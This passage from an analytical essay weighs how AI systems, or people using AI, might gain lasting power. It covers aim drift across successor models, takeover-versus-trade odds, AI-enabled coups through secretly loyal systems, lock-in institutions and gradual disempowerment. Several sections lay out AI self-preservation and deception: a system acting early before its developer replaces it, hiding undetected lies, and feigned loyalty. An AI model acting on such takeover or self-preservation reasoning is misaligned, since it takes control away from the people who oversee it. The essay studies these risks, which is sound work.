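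If developers cannot reliably give an AI system the aims they intend, the system should worry about its successors for the same reason that people should worry about AI. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the aims of the one before, the original aims have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. At 99 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. A system might avoid the problem by changing itself in small steps, or by running more copies without training anything new. It might also understand its own workings better than its developers did. But a long chain of self-improvement would bring lasting power to the system that started it only if some system learned to pass on its aims reliably, which its human developers had failed to do.

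### Copies in place of staff

Copies of one AI system might avoid some of the problems that weaken large companies. Managers at American steel companies left costs to their successors, but a copy with no career or retirement to plan for has no reason to do this.

Identical copies don't necessarily cooperate, though. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the same house. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, raises this problem for digital copies of human brains, since each copy might pursue its own happiness. Copies of an AI system that wanted above all to keep itself running would have the same problem. Copies that wanted the same outcome for the world would cooperate better, at least until they learned different things and began to disagree about how to achieve it.

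Copies also share the same faults. If eleven advisers each make a mistake one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. If all eleven are copies with the same blind spot, they will be wrong together one time in ten. A trick that fools one copy would probably fool the rest too. Managers who disagree may slow a company down, but one of them might notice an error the others miss. So an organisation of copies might have fewer quarrels than a company but be easier to bring down all at once.

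### Replacement and opposition

The developer can also replace the system. Leading models soon lose first place, and a developer that retires a model usually moves its customers to the next one. Customers' dependence therefore protects the developer's income more than it protects any particular model. There may be exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues mention a growing number of people who describe AI models as close friends, and these people might object if a developer withdrew one.

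A system that expects its developer to replace it has a reason to act early, while it is still weak and likely to fail. Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots". They would give people evidence of the danger and time to respond, but he doubts this would be enough. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody detects. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so fewer incidents could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that their systems have learned to hide it. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

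If people discovered an attempt, they would probably resist it, and they would have AI of their own. Carlsmith expects the world to have much better defences by then, some of them built with AI systems that do what people want. Rival AI systems with different aims would also lose out if one of them took over, but they might cooperate against people if each expected to do better in a world people no longer controlled. An AI system could also divide its opponents, as rising states did, by offering separate deals to companies or governments.

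A system strong enough to fight might still prefer to trade, because conflict is wasteful and risky. Suppose an attempted takeover would destroy a fifth of the world's wealth and leave the winner with the rest. The attempt would be worth, on average, 40 per cent of today's wealth if it had a 50 per cent chance of success, but only 8 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance. If the system cared only about the average and could lawfully earn 10 per cent of today's wealth, it would do better to fight at the higher odds and trade at the lower.

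At present, an AI system can't lawfully own anything, so it can't build wealth of its own through trade. Property rights would give AI systems something to lose, which would weaken the motive for a takeover. They would also remove one of the strongest limits on a system's growth, because the courts would protect its gains instead of returning them to somebody else.

Some sceptics think people already know how to live with powerful agents whose aims differ from their own. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but other people and organisations can keep the resulting problems "under control" (quoted in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*). *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply, objects that the governments of the United States and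 China are much more powerful than any corporation, and that if the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest risk, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more broadly that her objections are either answered by existing work or disappear if the argument for AI risk is stated slightly differently.

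The comparison with corporations supports Grace only if two conditions hold. A corporation usually has a stronger government above it, and its human staff can refuse an order, leave or talk to a journalist. A government has no stronger authority above it, but it still depends on people to carry out its orders. An AI system that needed neither human staff nor anyone's permission would differ from both corporations and governments.

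### Ageing and succession

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make power last longer, because software need not age, whereas leaders grow old even if nobody can overthrow their government. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With AGI, the paper argues, it would become feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

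Such an institution would store its goals in digital minds, because written rules can't cover every case. No one can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but a stored mind could answer questions about it. The institution would keep copies all over the world, so that no local disaster could destroy them all, and use error correction to repair any damage. AI systems that shared its goals would do all of its work.

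The hardest part is keeping those goals from changing as the systems learn. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. When a difficult case came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the case to each one differently and see whether they agreed. If an idea kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could avoid it or, in the extreme, stop developing philosophy and technology altogether.

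In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) rejects a similar argument in a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson writes that firms, cities and nations don't have to die, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't bring dominance, since it is easy to imagine a world full of competing immortals.

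Resetting an AI system to a stored copy answers part of this objection. A firm's values change partly because new people join it, and a program often stops working because people have changed the other programs it relies on. The stored copy stays the same as the world changes, so a reset system must either learn about the world again, which might shift its goals, or act on old knowledge. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that learning could cause drift and expresses less confidence in this part of the argument than in the storage of information.

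An institution could halt technology safely only if it had no rivals, so the argument assumes one that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It addresses how long that dominance could last, and gives no reason to expect an AI system to become dominant. The claim is also only that such an institution is feasible, with little discussion of how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, calls his own discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

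Ageing may also matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when *AGI and Lock-in* cited it, indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. That would make sense if insiders remove many dictators before old age ends their rule. To stay in power for centuries, a ruler would have to stop depending on other people as well as stop ageing.

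### People who use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson and his co-authors argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. A head of state might replace many of them with AI systems and robots that obey one person.

The head of an AI company might do the same thing in secret. After replacing most of the research staff with obedient AI systems, the company head could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces were using AI that secretly served the company head. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other people's military systems.

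People who plan a coup already have much of what an AI system lacks. They may own a company or command an army, and the law lets them keep what they earn. Opponents might therefore have no legal grounds to stop them until very late. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put presidential orders first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the deployment.

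Automation would also remove the check that comes from needing many people to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each of whom has a 70 per cent chance of obeying, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten obey is about 3 per cent. If copies of one AI system replace them, the coup's success depends only on whether that system obeys. A system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger safeguard than ten human commanders, but a leader could remove that safeguard by corrupting a single design.

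The plan needs AI that is far more capable than today's and truly loyal. If the AI only pretended to be loyal, the plotters might seize power and then lose it to the AI, as Forethought acknowledges. Researchers have built AI models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, but the deception is still basic and easy to discover. Exclusive access to the best AI is also hard to achieve while several developers are only months apart. Forethought expects a lead of a few months to matter much more once AI does most of the research, but this depends on how strongly each advance in AI speeds up the next, which is still unsettled.

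A coup would not require a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. For this reason, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would protect against a coup by keeping more than one decision-maker in the system, as ten human commanders do today.

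### Dependence without an owner

Power could also pass to AI systems without a coup. Hanson thinks only a scenario like Bostrom's, in which one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, seems even remotely capable of fixing one set of values for ever, and he is sceptical of that scenario. Carlsmith fears that humans could lose control even without a single winner, and his concern doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that power could pass to AI systems even if none of them sought it.

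Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people at all. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century. Governments similarly need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

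Governments that live on oil revenue provide some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a government still needs its people can outlast that need, at least for some decades.

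Several feedback loops could deepen dependence on AI. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Students have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI harder to do without. Companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and so win policies that favour wider use of AI. As more of culture and social life passes through AI, people who avoid it miss out on more, which is a network effect.

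Firms could come to depend on AI in general without depending on any one developer, much as typists depend on QWERTY, a standard nobody owns. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI could switch to another developer's model in a day, but if every other firm had also replaced its accountants, there might soon be none left to hire. A high displacement rate among models would then not be reassuring, because dependence on AI could keep growing even if each model lost its place within weeks.

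The change might be hard to notice, because people could lose influence without becoming poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of output paid in wages fell from 60 to 6 per cent, workers would earn as much in total as before. But their share of spending would be only a tenth of what it was, so companies would have much less reason to compete for them as customers.

One objection is that the profits would go to the people who own the AI systems, and the systems would own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through shares or government payments, but think owners could still lose control if AI systems made decisions too fast and too complex for them to check. If governments collected the profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. But an owner who can't follow every decision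 can still notice a loss and change systems. The objection is therefore strongest where results are easy to measure, and weaker in areas like law or the news, where people might need AI even to judge whether AI was serving them well.

The brakes that limit a company would work very differently for the three kinds of holder:

| Brake | One AI system | People using AI | AI systems collectively |
|---|---|---|---|
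| Seizure of gains | Strong if others can find the gains | Weak while the group acts within the law | Weak, because most gains legally belong to people |
| Conflicting aims | Depends on whether copies want the same outcome | The AI may only pretend to be loyal | Systems compete, but this may not help people |
| Ageing and succession | Removed | Removed only if AI goes on serving the ruler's aims | Does not apply |
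| Newer models | Strong, unless the system escapes or shapes its successors | Weak if loyalty passes to the successors | Leave the dependence in place |
| Opposition | Likely once people notice | Likely, but AI can replace those who refuse | Hard to organise, because each user gains from using AI |

Opposition to AI systems as a group is weak for the same reason that a common standard is hard to abandon. A firm that gives up AI on its own loses business and hardly changes the outcome. A government could make all its firms give up AI together, but it would then have to worry about countries that did not. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this pressure applies to armies as well as companies.

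The strength of these feedbacks is unknown. Kulveit and colleagues argue for them without measuring them, but suggest possible measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did a third of all work, companies and governments would still need them. If it continued, turning back would become harder with each skill that people stopped learning, as it does with each adoption in Arthur's model.
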